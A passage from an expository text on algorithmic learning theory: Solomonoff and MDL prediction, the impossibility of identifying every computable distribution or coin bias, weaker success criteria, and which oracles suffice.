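If the true measure has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, this is about 35. The expected number of times the forecast is wrong by 0.1 or more is then at most about 3,500. Hutter and Muchnik add in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (2007) that the number of large errors is very unlikely to exceed a bound of this kind by much. None of these results shows when the errors will occur.

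If a program can list the candidates, the mixture is computable. The learner can give the ith candidate a weight of 2^(−i) and add up terms until the remaining weights are negligible. Solomonoff's own mixture includes every computable measure μ, with a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. To make a list possible, it also includes semimeasures, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1 because the program behind them may stop producing output. A program can approximate this mixture from below but cannot compute it.

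Solomonoff's mixture converges to the true forecasts with probability 1, but it can fail to converge on particular typical sequences. Hutter and Muchnik prove that such failures occur for at least one way of choosing the weights. In Milovanov's version, α is a number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits are typical for a fair coin. A program can approximate α from below. One component of the mixture spreads its probability evenly over the numbers less than α. Whenever the next digit of α is 0, this component forecasts 0 with certainty, because a 1 would lead to a number greater than α. If its weight is large enough, the mixture's forecasts stay far from 1/2 at infinitely many of these digits. A fair coin produces this sequence with probability 0, so the example does not contradict convergence with probability 1.

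Milovanov proposes a method that avoids these exceptions by forecasting with the single measure Q that minimises 3K(Q) − log₂ Q(x), where x is the data so far. The 3K(Q) term penalises complicated measures so heavily that only finitely many can ever score as low as the true one. Those that do not fit the data eventually stop being selected, and the forecasts of those that do fit converge to the true ones by Vovk's theorem. The method therefore succeeds on every typical sequence. However, its proven bound on the expected total squared error is much worse than Solomonoff's. For a true measure P, it grows in proportion to K(P) × 2^(1.5K(P)), whereas Solomonoff's grows in proportion to K(P).

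### The shortest description without independent draws

In *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, Hutter (2009) studies the minimum description length (MDL) rule that Barron and Cover used for independent draws, but allows observations to depend on each other in any way. After each observation, the learner forecasts with the measure Q that minimizes the sum of K(Q), the length of Q's own description, and the length of the data's description under Q. Hutter proves that if the true measure is on a countable list, the learner's forecasts of the whole future almost surely converge to the true ones.

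The learner may nevertheless keep changing its choice forever. Hutter's example compares a coin of fixed bias with one whose bias approaches that value over time, but is sometimes above it and sometimes below. For a suitable sequence of biases, each coin almost surely has the shorter total description infinitely often. The forecasts still converge because the two coins become indistinguishable. Vitányi and Chater's learner avoids this instability because it keeps an entry until that entry's own deficiency bound becomes too large, and never compares how well two measures fit.

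A learner that uses a mixture can learn much faster than one that follows a single candidate at a time. Suppose each candidate is a fixed sequence of bits and the true one is mth on the list. A learner that follows the first candidate not yet ruled out can make as many as m − 1 errors. If a learner takes a weighted majority vote among the remaining candidates, each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. With weights proportional to 1/i², it makes at most about 2 log₂ m errors. When m is 1,000, the limit is 999 errors for the first learner and about 20 for the second. For random sources, Hutter's bound on the total error of next-step forecasts grows in proportion to 2^(K(P)) for MDL, but only to K(P) for a mixture with weights 2^(−K(Q)).

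Because Hutter's theorem covers the whole future, a learner with enough data could stop choosing new measures and keep its current one. There is no general limit on how much data this takes, because a source that has printed only 0s so far may still switch to 1s at any later point.

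## Why no algorithm identifies every computable distribution

Both of Vitányi and Chater's theorems start from a set of programs fixed in advance, and no such set covers every computable distribution. Bienvenu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can identify every computable distribution, with or without such a set, even if the source is only a coin.

### No program can list them all

Suppose a program lists computable distributions p₁, p₂, p₃, … over the positive whole numbers. Another program can then compute a distribution p that is missing from the list. It groups the outcomes into pairs, (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and so on, and gives the ith pair a total probability of 1/2ⁱ. It splits each total 1:2 or 2:1 between the two outcomes.

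To choose the split, it calculates the probability pᵢ assigns to the first outcome of the ith pair, to within a twelfth of the pair's total probability. If the result is below half the total, p assigns two thirds of the total to the first outcome. Otherwise p assigns it one third. In both cases p and pᵢ disagree about that outcome, even allowing for the error in the calculation.

| Pair | Total under p | Listed probability of first outcome | Half the total | Split under p |
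| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | 1/2 | p₁(1) = 0.40 | 0.25 | 1/6 and 1/3 |
| (3, 4) | 1/4 | p₂(3) = 0.05 | 0.125 | 1/6 and 1/12 |
| (5, 6) | 1/8 | p₃(5) = 0.03 | 0.0625 | 1/12 and 1/24 |

The totals 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … add up to 1, so p is a distribution. It is computable because each probability takes one finite calculation. It also differs from every distribution on the list.

Vitányi and Chater state this result as a lemma, but their printed construction does not work. It also changes the outcomes in pairs, but it takes the total for each pair from the listed distributions, so the new probabilities add up to p₁(1) + p₂(2) + p₃(3) + …, which need not equal 1. For example, if p₁(1) and p₂(2) are both 0.9, the first outcome gets a "probability" of 1.71. The lemma is still true, because the construction works when the pair totals are fixed.

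A coin has only two outcomes, so its bias needs a separate argument. Given a list of computable biases, a program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and calculates the first listed bias to within 0.1. If the result is below 1/2, the program keeps the last third of the interval, and otherwise the first third, so the listed bias lies outside the third it keeps. It then treats the second listed bias the same way within that third, and so on. The intervals shrink to a computable bias that is not on the list.

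A co-c.e. set cannot cover all computable distributions either. Repairing its doubtful programs as described earlier would turn the set into a list of genuine distributions, and the argument above applies to that list.

A list of all programs includes every computable distribution. The argument does not apply to this list, because the calculation of p would run forever once it reached a program that never returns a value.

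### Unlistable classes that a learner can identify

A learner may be able to identify every distribution in a class even if no program can list the class. One example is the class of coins with bias 1/k, where k is the number of a program that halts on every input. No program can list this class, but a learner that identifies every rational bias identifies every coin in it.

That class lies inside a listable one, but others do not. One example is a class of coins whose biases have only 3s and 4s as decimal digits. In each bias, the number of 4s before the first 3 is the number of a program that computes the bias. If 0.44434334… is such a bias, for instance, program 3 computes it. A learner can identify every coin in this class almost surely by estimating the bias from the frequency of heads, counting the opening 4s, and naming the program with that number. Biases with different numbers of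 opening 4s are separated by a gap, so the count is eventually right and stays right.

No list can include all these self-describing coins. Stephen Kleene proved that a program can use its own number. So for any computable sequence of 3s and 4s, some program prints its own number as a run of 4s, then a 3, then the sequence. If a list included all the self-describing coins, cutting off the openings would give a list of all computable sequences of 3s and 4s, which the interval argument also rules out.

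A proof that learning is impossible must therefore deal with the learner directly. It can follow an older proof about sequences with no randomness, in which the learner sees the bits of a computable sequence and must find a program for it. For any learner, the following procedure produces a sequence that the learner fails to identify. The procedure shows 0s until the learner names a program that predicts another 0, then shows a 1, and repeats these steps forever. If the learner can identify every computable sequence, each wait ends, because an endless run of 0s from that point would be a computable sequence. The procedure therefore computes an infinite sequence about which the learner is wrong infinitely often.

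Barmpalias and colleagues prove that some learner can identify a class of coins with computable biases exactly when some learner can identify the binary expansions of those biases as sequences. This holds for both EX and BC success. Since no learner can identify all computable sequences, none can identify all coins with computable biases by either standard.

### A claim that was too strong

Vitányi and Chater (2012) had claimed to prove the opposite in *Identification of Probabilities of Languages*, that an algorithm can identify every computable distribution with a finite mean. Because no program can list these distributions, they started from a list of all functions that a program can approximate from below and whose values sum to at most 1. They then tried to pick out the functions whose values sum to exactly 1.

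The 2012 claim relied on the unusual assumption that the algorithm has round-off errors of a known size and treats any equation that holds to within that error as true. The result is therefore about approximation. If the permitted error is 0.001 and the coin's bias is 0.5004, a learner that lists 1/2 before 0.5004 can settle on 1/2. For algorithms without round-off errors, the preprint claimed only that the learner names the true distribution infinitely often.

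In 2013 Vitányi and Chater dropped the round-off errors and claimed that every computable distribution with a finite mean can be identified exactly. They made a similar claim for dependent data with finitely many possible outcomes.

Any method that searches such a list must either reject programs that are slow to converge or wait for them, and both choices can fail. After a million tosses of a fair coin, the frequency-matching rule allows a margin of 0.0037, but a slow program for the true distribution may have raised its approximation for heads only to 0.49. If the learner rejects this program, it may keep rejecting the true distribution, since the margin can go on shrinking faster than the approximation improves. If it waits, it may wait forever on a different program whose approximation never rises above 0.49. Allowing a fixed round-off error avoids this dilemma, but the learner may then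 accept a distribution that is only close to the true one.

At the 2014 conference on Algorithmic Learning Theory, Laurent Bienvenu, Benoit Monin and Alexander Shen showed that the claim was false. Every coin has a finite mean, so the condition on the mean does not make the claim true. They published the journal version with Santiago Figueira in 2018.

Vitányi and Chater describe the error in an appendix to their 2017 article, written at a referee's request. After a long email exchange with Bienvenu, they traced it to the sifting step, and from then on they assumed a c.e. or co-c.e. set of genuine distributions at the outset. They date the faulty approach to their 2012 preprint and the repair to their 2013 one, but the first version of the 2013 preprint, which the refutation cites, still made the full claim. The correction also affects their 2011 article with Anne Hsu on language acquisition,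 which had announced the result for all computable probabilities.

### A coin built to mislead the learner

No single toss refutes a guess about a coin's bias, so the argument with 0s and 1s must be modified. Suppose a learner almost surely identifies every coin with a computable bias. A program can then compute a bias on which that learner fails, so no such learner exists.

At each stage the program has a current bias b, starting with 1/2. It searches for a number of tosses n and a small distance η that meet two conditions:

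- Raising the bias from b by up to η changes the probability of any event in the first n tosses by less than 1%.
- If the bias is b, the learner's guess after n tosses lies within η/4 of b with probability at least 99%.

The program then restricts its final bias to the interval between b + η/2 and b + η. It picks a fraction inside that interval as the new b and repeats the search with a larger n and an η small enough that the new b + η is also inside the interval.

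Each search ends because the learner almost surely settles on b. After enough tosses, it outputs b itself with probability above 99%, and any sufficiently small η then works. The table shows an imaginary learner at three stages.

| Stage | Current bias | Tosses until the learner names it | Distance η |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.5002 | 200 million | 0.0000007 |
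| 3 | 0.5002005 | 30 trillion | 0.0000000018 |

In 1,000 tosses, a coin of bias 0.5003 produces on average 0.3 more heads than a fair coin, while chance typically moves the count by about 16. So with probability at least 98%, the learner still guesses 1/2 or something very close to it. That guess is wrong, because the final bias is at least 0.50015. The same thing happens after 200 million tosses, after 30 trillion, and at every later stage.

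The intervals shrink to a single bias, and the procedure is a program for computing it. With this coin, the learner is wrong infinitely often with probability at least 98%, which contradicts the assumption. If the learner is the frequency-matching rule with a list of all rationals, the searches still succeed, because the rule identifies each fraction that the program tries. The final bias must then be irrational, since the rule identifies every rational bias.

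### Allowing the learner more freedom

Bienvenu and colleagues prove a much stronger result, in which the learner need not settle on one distribution and may guess any computable measure, including one that makes the tosses depend on each other. They say the learner succeeds with bounded deficiency (BD) if there is a number d such that, from some point on, every guess is a computable measure for which the data have a randomness deficiency of at most d. The learner may therefore switch forever among measures that fit the data this well.

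BC success implies BD success, because a deficiency depends on the measure and not on the program that computes it. The converse is false. The machine M′ described earlier tosses a coin and then either prints zeros forever or imitates M. If the data are typical for M with a deficiency of 6, their deficiency for M′ is at most 7, so a learner that alternates between M and M′ forever has BD success with d = 7 but not BC success. A learner does not have BD success if it moves on to a machine that imitates M′ in the same way, then to one that imitates that machine, and so on forever. Once the data contain a 1, each step adds a bit to the deficiency, so no d is large enough.

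For coins, the theorem states that for any δ > 0, every algorithm has BD success with probability less than δ on some coin with a computable bias. The same limit applies to the computable distributions, the computable Markov chains and the computable measures, because each of these classes includes all such coins.

The theorem would be false if δ could vary from coin to coin. A learner could count the heads before the first tail, output the program with that number, and ignore all later tosses. If program 40 computes the measure of a fair coin, this learner is right about that coin with probability 1/2⁴¹. It has a positive probability of success for every computable bias strictly between 0 and 1, but these probabilities have no positive lower bound.

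### Which classes of sources the theorem covers

The general version concerns a class of measures, which may include non-computable ones, but the learner has to succeed only on the computable ones. It uses small regions of the space of measures, each of which a program can describe with finitely many fractions. For coins, a region is an interval of biases. The class must meet three conditions.

1. **It is effectively closed.** A program can list regions that together cover everything outside the class.
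2. **It is computably enumerable, in the sense used for closed sets.** A program can list all the regions that contain a member of the class.
3. **It has room to escape any guess.** For every computable measure ν, each region that contains a member of the class also contains a computable member orthogonal to ν.

Two measures are orthogonal if some event has probability 1 under one and probability 0 under the other. The measures for two coins of different bias are orthogonal because the coins' frequencies of heads approach different limits. If two computable measures are orthogonal, no sequence is typical for both.

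The class of all coins meets the three conditions. So does the class of sources described earlier, in which a 1 follows k zeros with probability p/(k + 1).

An example shows why the third condition requires a computable member. Suppose a machine picks a bias uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then tosses a coin of that bias forever. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of another head is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so the machine's measure is computable. This measure is orthogonal to that of every individual coin, because the machine has zero probability of picking exactly that coin's bias. But the machine's output is almost surely typical for its measure, so for almost every bias, the tosses of a coin with that bias are almost surely typical for the machine's measure too. *Effective Aspects of Bernoulli Randomness* (2019) cites a sharper result, published by V'yugin and Hoyrup in 2012 and 2013,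 that if a coin's bias is a Martin-Löf random number, every sequence typical for the coin is also typical for some computable measure.

A learner that outputs this machine at the start and ignores the data is therefore almost surely right about a coin whose bias is picked at random. But it is wrong about every coin with a computable bias, because the deficiency then grows without bound. For a fair coin, the deficiency grows by roughly half a bit each time the number of tosses doubles, so it is only about ten bits after a million tosses.

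Bienvenu and colleagues check the third condition for coins by counting. A given measure ν can fail to be orthogonal to only countably many coins, and every interval contains uncountably many biases, so every interval contains biases orthogonal to ν. These might all be uncomputable, since the computable biases are also countable, but a program can find a computable one by searching. For k = 1, 2, 3, …, it looks for a finite set of toss patterns that has a probability below 2^(−k) under ν but above 1 − 2^(−k) for every bias in some smaller interval. Each search succeeds because the current interval contains biases orthogonal to ν. The intervals shrink to a computable bias that is also orthogonal to ν.

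Bienvenu and colleagues also ask whether all three conditions are necessary, and show that the third is. Their example is the class of machines that print 0s forever with probability p and 1s forever otherwise. This class meets the first two conditions, but a learner can name a fitting measure after one bit.

The paper uses the coins with rational biases, which a learner can identify, to show that the class must be closed. But that class also breaks the third condition. A machine that picks a rational bias at random, giving each a positive probability, has a computable measure that is orthogonal to none of these coins. A variant of the self-describing coins is a better example because closedness is the only condition it fails. The decimal digits of each bias are 3s, 4s and finitely many 5s, and the run of 4s after the last 5 gives the number of a program for the bias. A learner reads more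 and more digits from the frequency of heads and always uses the last 5 it has seen, so it eventually names the right program. The class meets the second and third conditions because, after any opening digits, a program can add a 5, its own number as a run of 4s, and then digits that avoid a given measure.

Bienvenu and colleagues have no example showing that the second condition is necessary. That condition holds whenever a program can list members of the class that come arbitrarily close to all the others, as the rational biases do for coins.

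### The proof

The misleading coin described above does not prove the full theorem. If the learner succeeds with only 10% probability, the same construction gives a coin on which the learner is wrong infinitely often with about 10% probability, and it may still succeed otherwise. Bienvenu and colleagues therefore start from a coin whose probability of error is already about as high as small changes of bias can make it, and show that one more small change would raise it further.

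Suppose some learner has BD success with probability at least δ on every coin with a computable bias. The numbers below are for δ = 0.1.

Let W(N) be the set of infinite toss sequences for which at least one guess, made after N or more tosses, has a deficiency greater than N. The deficiency is that of the whole sequence, so later tosses can reveal that an earlier guess has a large deficiency. If a sequence belongs to W(N), a program can confirm this after finitely many tosses, because lower bounds on a deficiency only rise. The program runs the guess until every measure that the guess could still describe has a deficiency greater than N, so it doesn't need to know whether the guess computes a measure.

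The sets W(N) shrink as N grows. If the learner succeeds on a sequence, the deficiencies of its guesses eventually stay below some bound, so the sequence lies outside W(N) for every large enough N. The learner therefore fails on any sequence that belongs to every W(N).

**The threshold.** Call a level x reachable if, for every N, each interval of biases contains a coin that gives W(N) a probability greater than x. Level 1 is not reachable, and any level below a reachable one is reachable. There is therefore a point at which reachable levels give way to unreachable ones. Choose a reachable level s and an unreachable level t on either side of it, less than δ/10 apart, for example 0.296 and 0.304. (If even 0 is unreachable, s can be a negative number close to 0.)

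Because 0.304 is unreachable, there are a number N and an interval I such that every coin with a bias in I gives W(N) a probability of at most 0.304. The rest of the proof consists of finding a coin in I that gives W(N) a probability above 0.304.

**Constructing a computable bias.** Since 0.296 is reachable, some bias in I gives W(0) a probability greater than 0.296. Finitely many toss patterns, each enough to confirm membership in W(0), then have a total probability above 0.296. This total changes continuously with the bias, so it stays above 0.296 throughout some smaller interval. Within that interval, a program can find a smaller one where W(1) also has probability above 0.296, then a smaller one for W(2), and so on. The intervals shrink to a computable bias p*, which gives every W(n) a probability of at least 0.296. For a general class, the second condition makes this search possible,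 and the first ensures that its limit belongs to the class.

Since p* is computable, the learner succeeds on this coin with a probability of at least 0.1. Success may take arbitrarily long to set in, but there is a number M, larger than N, such that with a probability of nearly 0.1, every guess from toss M onwards is a genuine measure with a deficiency of at most M.

W(M) also has a probability of at least 0.296, and finitely many toss patterns account for nearly all of it. Let K be a number of tosses, at least M, that is enough to complete all these patterns. The 2ᴷ possible results of the first K tosses then fall into three groups:

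- those that already confirm membership of W(M), with a total probability of nearly 0.296 or more
- others after which the learner's guess is a genuine measure
- others after which its guess is not a measure at all

Every sequence on which the learner has succeeded by toss M begins with a result in the second group, so that group's total probability is nearly 0.1 or more. The learner makes only finitely many different guesses after the results in that group.

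We apply the third condition with ν as the average of those guesses. This gives a computable bias p′ in I, as close to p* as we like, whose coin is orthogonal to every one of them. If p′ is close enough to p*, the probabilities of the three groups hardly change.

A sequence of tosses of the coin with bias p′ is almost surely typical for that coin, so it is not typical for any of the finitely many guesses, and its deficiency for each of them is infinite. If the first K tosses give a result in the second group, the learner's guess at toss K is a visible error, and the sequence belongs to W(M). Sequences that begin with a result in the first group already belong to W(M). The probability of W(M) under p′ is therefore nearly 0.296 + 0.1 = 0.396, and the probability of W(N) is at least as high because W(N) contains W(M). But p′ lies in I, where the probability of W(N) is at most 0.304, and this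 contradiction proves the theorem.

The proof finds p* by running the learner. If the learner uses an oracle, the search must use it too, so the bias it finds may not be computable. The learner does not have to succeed on a coin with a non-computable bias, so the theorem does not rule out the ideal learner, which has a non-computable list of all computable biases.

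## Weaker kinds of success and stronger learners

No algorithm identifies every computable measure, even if it may switch forever among measures whose randomness deficiencies stay below a fixed bound. If the bound is removed, one algorithm succeeds for every computable measure. A learner can also meet the original standard for every computable measure if it has a powerful enough oracle, and there is an exact description of which oracles are powerful enough.

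### Four criteria of success

Bienvenu and colleagues compare four criteria, each of which implies the next. EX success means settling on one program. BC success means settling on one measure, though the programs for it may keep changing. BD success means that every guess from some point on fits the data with a deficiency below some fixed number. Unbounded-deficiency (UD) success, the weakest, also requires every guess from some point on to fit the data, but the deficiencies may grow without limit.

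A single run of tosses can separate the four. Suppose the tosses are typical for a fair coin, with a deficiency of 6, and programs 12 and 57 both compute the fair coin's measure. M₁, like the machine M′ described earlier, either prints zeros forever or imitates the fair coin. M₂ either prints zeros forever or imitates M₁, M₃ does the same with M₂, and so on.

| Guesses from some point on | Strongest criterion met | What keeps changing |
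| --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 12, 12, 12, … | EX | Nothing |
| 12, 57, 12, 57, … | BC | The program |
| Fair coin, M₁, fair coin, M₁, … | BD | The measure, with a deficiency of at most 7 |
| M₁, M₂, M₃, M₄, … | UD | The measure, with a deficiency that grows by about a bit per guess |

All four criteria let the learner name any computable measure that fits. Barmpalias and colleagues show that if the learner must instead name a member of a given class, a smaller class can be harder to learn than a larger one. Suppose that for each i there are two possible data sequences, aᵢ and bᵢ, and three sources: one always prints aᵢ, one always prints bᵢ, and one picks between them at random. If the class contains all three sources for every i, a learner that sees aᵢ can safely name the source that always prints it. Now suppose the class contains, for each i, only the source that always prints aᵢ or only the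 random one. The learner has to know which of the two is in the class, and the choice can follow a pattern too complicated for any program to work out, even in the limit.

### Fitting measures without a bound

Bienvenu and colleagues found an algorithm that achieves UD success on every sequence that is typical for some computable measure. They had earlier conjectured that UD success for every computable measure was impossible too.

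Leo Harrington had proved a similar result for computable sequences with no randomness. After seeing the data σ, Harrington's learner outputs a program. To compute the mth bit, this program spends m steps searching for the lowest-numbered program that reproduces σ, and then runs the program it found. Let e be the lowest-numbered program for the true sequence. Every program before e gives a wrong bit or fails to halt at some position. Once σ is long enough to include all these failures, the search finds e whenever m is large enough. From then on, each guess is right about all but finitely many bits, though the wrong bits may differ from one guess to the next.

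For measures, the learner starts from a list of all programs that might compute one, including programs that stop answering at some length. It can restrict the list to measures whose probabilities are positive fractions, because any sequence that is typical for a computable measure is also typical for one of these. Each program e then gets a score on the data σ:

score(e, σ) = K(e) + the largest value of [log₂ 1/μₑ(τ) − K(τ)] over all beginnings τ of σ, rounded up.

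K(e) is the complexity of the program's index, and the rest of the score is the deficiency visible so far. The score is infinite if the program gives no answer for some prefix of σ. The lowest score is best, and ties go to the lower index.

The table gives imaginary scores for four programs on tosses of a fair coin.

| Program | Complexity | Score after 100 tosses | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
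| Answers like a fair coin up to toss 500, then gets stuck | 9 | 13 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Coin of bias 0.6 | 10 | 17 | 45 | 310 |
| Fair coin | 12 | 16 | 18 | 18 |
| M₁ | 15 | 20 | 22 | 22 |

The stuck program leads after 100 tosses, but the fair coin overtakes it and stays ahead. In general, a program's score never falls as the data grow, because it uses the largest deficiency seen so far. If some program's score never exceeds 18, a program with complexity above 18 can never beat it. Only finitely many programs remain, and each one's score eventually either stops rising or exceeds 18. The best-scoring program therefore stays the same from some point on. Its score stays finite, so it computes a measure that fits the data.

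Milovanov's prediction rule uses a similar score, but with the current fit instead of the worst fit so far. The current fits of two good measures can overtake each other repeatedly, so the proof doesn't rule out the rule switching between them forever. If the true measure P has complexity K(P) and the data have deficiency D for it, the rule uses at most about 2^((3K(P) + D)/2) different measures. With K(P) = 20 and D = 6, this bound is more than eight billion. Milovanov knows of no case in which the number of measures grows exponentially, and hopes that the true bound is far lower.

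### Replacing the halting oracle

No program can calculate Bienvenu and colleagues' score, since no program can compute K or decide whether any given program halts. A learner with an oracle for the halting problem can do both. It finds any program with a finite score s, uses the oracle to find all programs with a complexity of at most s, and compares their scores. It can therefore achieve EX success for every computable measure.

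Without the oracle, the learner can use trial and error, as Putnam's procedures do. For any fixed data σ, an ordinary program can print a series of indices e₀, e₁, e₂, … that from some point on all equal the best-scoring index. But the learner cannot wait for the end of the series, because it never knows which change is the last. It instead names a new program that has σ built in and generates the series itself. The new program computes a measure ν from the series in two steps:

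1. It treats every entry in the series as a separate candidate and compares the probabilities they give. Whenever two candidates disagree about the same string, it removes both.
2. To forecast the Nth symbol, it carries out N steps of these comparisons and then uses the forecast of whichever surviving candidate answers first.

Only finitely many entries are wrong, and each can remove at most one right entry along with itself. Infinitely many right entries therefore remain, so ν always has a forecast. After finitely many symbols, every remaining candidate agrees with the best-scoring measure wherever the candidate gives an output, and ν then makes the same forecasts as that measure.

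The earlier forecasts may be wrong, but they raise the deficiency by only a limited amount. Suppose the first 20 forecasts are wrong, and each gives every possible symbol at least an eighth of the probability it should have. Then ν gives the data at least 1/8²⁰ = 1/2⁶⁰ of the probability that the best-scoring measure does, so the deficiency is at most 60 bits higher and the data are still typical for ν.

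Bienvenu and colleagues state this construction for the case where the best-scoring program always computes a measure. On short data, the best-scoring program may not compute one, as with the stuck program in the table. The learner's guess may then get stuck too. This affects only finitely many guesses on any typical sequence, so the theorem still holds.

The construction repeats for each new observation. The series for longer data may take longer to settle, so the wrong forecasts may continue for longer and the deficiency may grow from one guess to the next. By the impossibility theorem, no algorithm can always prevent this.

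The learner also cannot avoid changing its guess by naming one very broad measure. Picking the bias uniformly at random fails for every coin with a computable bias, and *Effective Aspects of Bernoulli Randomness* proves that no other computable way of picking the bias works for all these coins. A method that worked would have to give every computable bias a positive probability. But for any such method, a program can find a computable bias with probability 0 by repeatedly halving an interval and keeping the less probable half.

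### Why fitting measures may not help with forecasts

The forecasts of any fitting measure eventually converge to the true ones, but a learner with UD success may replace each measure before that happens. The learner's forecast of the next symbol can then be badly wrong infinitely often.

This must happen for some computable sequence. Suppose the learner's guesses eventually gave the correct next bit the higher probability on every computable sequence. Another learner could then output, after each observation, a program that continues the data by repeatedly adding the more probable next bit. Once the forecasts were always right, each of these programs would compute the true sequence. The second learner would then have BC success on every computable sequence, which is impossible.

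Recent work on prediction supports the same conclusion. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) proves that no computable predictor can compete with all computable predictors, and stresses that the difficulty of listing them is not the only obstacle. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) considers computable methods that forecast the chances of the next observation. For each of three criteria of success, the measures that such a method can learn form an effectively meagre subset of the computable measures, meaning they are rare in a topological sense adapted to computable objects.

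UD success is therefore much weaker than its definition suggests. Eventually, the learner's latest measure is always one that could have produced the data, but it may not help predict what comes next.

### Naming one index infinitely often

Barmpalias and Stephan weaken the standard differently, by using partial learning. The learner must name exactly one index infinitely often, and that index must belong to a computable measure that fits the data. The learner may name any other index, right or wrong, only finitely many times. Daniel Osherson, Michael Stob and Scott Weinstein introduced this criterion for sequences without randomness. Barmpalias and Stephan prove that a single algorithm meets this criterion for every computable measure.

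A learner can name a correct index infinitely often without looking at the data, by naming 1, then 1 and 2, then 1, 2 and 3, and so on. The difficulty is to stop the wrong indices from recurring forever.

The algorithm uses the fact that a program for a measure keeps computing probabilities for longer and longer strings, while a stuck program makes such progress only finitely often. At each step, the learner chooses the lowest-numbered program that has just made progress and whose visible deficiency is no higher than its index. If an earlier program that also passes the deficiency test makes progress later, the learner renames every program after it by adding steps that do nothing.

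Suppose program 2 fits the data but is slow, and program 3 is fast. The guesses might run

3a, 3a, 2, 3b, 3b, 3b, 2, 3c, 3c, …

where 3a, 3b and 3c are padded versions of program 3. Each time program 2 makes progress, the learner stops using the current version of program 3. Program 2 therefore recurs forever, and each version of program 3 appears only finitely often.

These guesses are hard to use at any finite time. If program 2 makes progress only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, then after a million steps the learner has guessed it six times and one version of program 3 about 900,000 times. The most frequent guess so far is therefore unreliable, and so is the latest one. The correct index may not have appeared yet. Someone who always trusts the latest guess may be wrong infinitely often with partial learning, but only finitely often with the other four criteria.

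### Which oracles are enough

The halting oracle makes EX success possible for every computable measure, but a weaker oracle can be enough. The learner needs to recognise, in the limit, which programs return a value on every input. An oracle that makes this possible is called high. A program with access to a high oracle can output a provisional answer for every program, and each answer changes only finitely often and ends up correct.

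Donald Martin proved in 1966 that an oracle is high exactly when it can be used to compute a function f that eventually exceeds every computable function. The learner can use f to decide how long to wait for a program. For each n, it allows the program f(n) steps to answer for all inputs up to n, and provisionally treats the program as stuck if that time runs out. If the program always answers, the time it needs is a computable function of n, so it runs out of time for only finitely many n. If the program gets stuck on some input, it runs out of time for every n from that input on.

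Barmpalias and Stephan prove that a learner with an oracle can achieve EX success on every computable measure exactly when the oracle is high. Leonard Adleman and Manuel Blum proved the same for computable sequences in 1991. Learning from random data therefore requires no stronger an oracle than learning from data without randomness.

A high oracle is enough because the learner can ignore the programs it currently classifies as stuck. From the rest, it outputs the one with the lowest sum of index and visible deficiency. Only finitely many programs can ever have a sum as low as that of a program that fits, and the learner eventually classifies all of them correctly.

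To prove the converse, Barmpalias and Stephan use a successful learner to compute a function that eventually exceeds every computable function. For each possible result of t tosses, they wait until one of two things happens:

- The program that the learner names has computed its probabilities for all strings of length t.
- The learner has abandoned that program on all but a tiny fraction of the possible continuations.

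One of these must happen, because otherwise a fair coin would, with positive probability, produce tosses on which the learner keeps a stuck program forever. Roughly, f(t) is the longest of these waits.

Suppose some computable function h were at least as large as f infinitely often. A program could then construct a source that behaves like a fair coin except at a few widely spaced tosses, chosen so that any measure that fits the data well takes longer than h to compute. For infinitely many t, the learner would stop waiting before a correct program had finished. It would then have to abandon that program on almost all continuations, and so would fail on this source. The argument also works if the learner only has to succeed with some fixed positive probability, such as 1%, so even a learner that fails often needs a high oracle.

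The number of questions the learner asks also matters. The halting oracle is high, but it doesn't help a learner that asks it only finitely many questions about each data sequence. An ordinary program can find each answer by trial and error, so a learner without the oracle could use provisional answers and end up with the same guess. Barmpalias and colleagues prove that finitely many questions to an oracle are enough exactly when that oracle, together with the halting oracle, can decide outright which programs return a value on every input.

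### Computing the bias without naming a program

A program that learns a coin's bias from its tosses can compute the digits of the bias even when it cannot find a program for them. The observed frequency converges to the bias, but the learner must determine when the frequency is close enough to print a digit. Bienvenu and Monin (2012), in *von Neumann's biased coin revisited*, give the example of a sequence whose first twenty bits are about half zeros. Either the bias is close to 1/2, or it is not and the first twenty bits are very atypical. A program can't rule out the second possibility after any finite number of tosses.

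An upper bound on the randomness deficiency does eventually rule it out. If the deficiency is at most 10 bits, the frequency of heads can't be far from the bias, because a large gap would be improbable enough to raise the deficiency above 10. Ignoring constants, the bias must lie within about 0.004 of the frequency after a million tosses, and within about 0.0005 after 100 million.

In layerwise learning, the learner receives a typical sequence and such a bound, and must compute the source's probabilities to any required precision. Bienvenu and Monin prove that a class of measures can be learned this way if and only if it lies inside an effectively closed class in which no two measures share a typical sequence. The class of all coins is one such class, so coins with computable biases are learnable layerwise, although no algorithm has even BD success on all of them.

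A layerwise learner prints digits of the bias for as long as it receives data, but never outputs a program for them. It can therefore also learn a bias that no program computes. A learner with EX success ends with a finite description of all the digits, including those that the data have not yet determined.

Kjos-Hanssen (2014), in *The probability distribution as a computational resource for randomness testing*, proves a related result: a sequence of tosses that passes every randomness test carried out without access to the bias also passes every test that uses it. *Effective Aspects of Bernoulli Randomness* explains that the results are connected because a program can compute the bias from any typical sequence of tosses, so access to the bias adds no information beyond the data.

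If the learner is not given a bound on the deficiency, it can start with a bound of 1. Whenever it finds that no bias is compatible with the tosses and the current bound, it raises the bound by 1 and starts again. The bound is eventually high enough, and from then on every digit is correct. But the learner can never determine whether it will have to start again.

### From digits to coins and back

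Once the learner has the correct digits, it still has to find a program for them. Barmpalias and colleagues proved that learning coins is equivalent to learning the digits of their biases, so finding that program is the whole difficulty.

One direction uses the procedure with the rising bound. The coin learner computes the digits of the bias from the tosses, passes them to the digit learner, and turns the program that the digit learner outputs into a program for the coin. The coin learner gets the digits wrong only finitely often, so its guesses settle whenever the digit learner's do.

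In the other direction, the learner sees the digits of a bias and can use a learner of coins. As it reads more digits, it can calculate the probability of each possible sequence of n tosses more precisely. It runs the learner of coins on each sequence and adds that sequence's probability to the weight of the index the learner of coins outputs. If the learner of coins almost surely settles on a correct index, then as n grows, the weight of every wrong index tends to 0 and at least one correct index keeps a positive weight.

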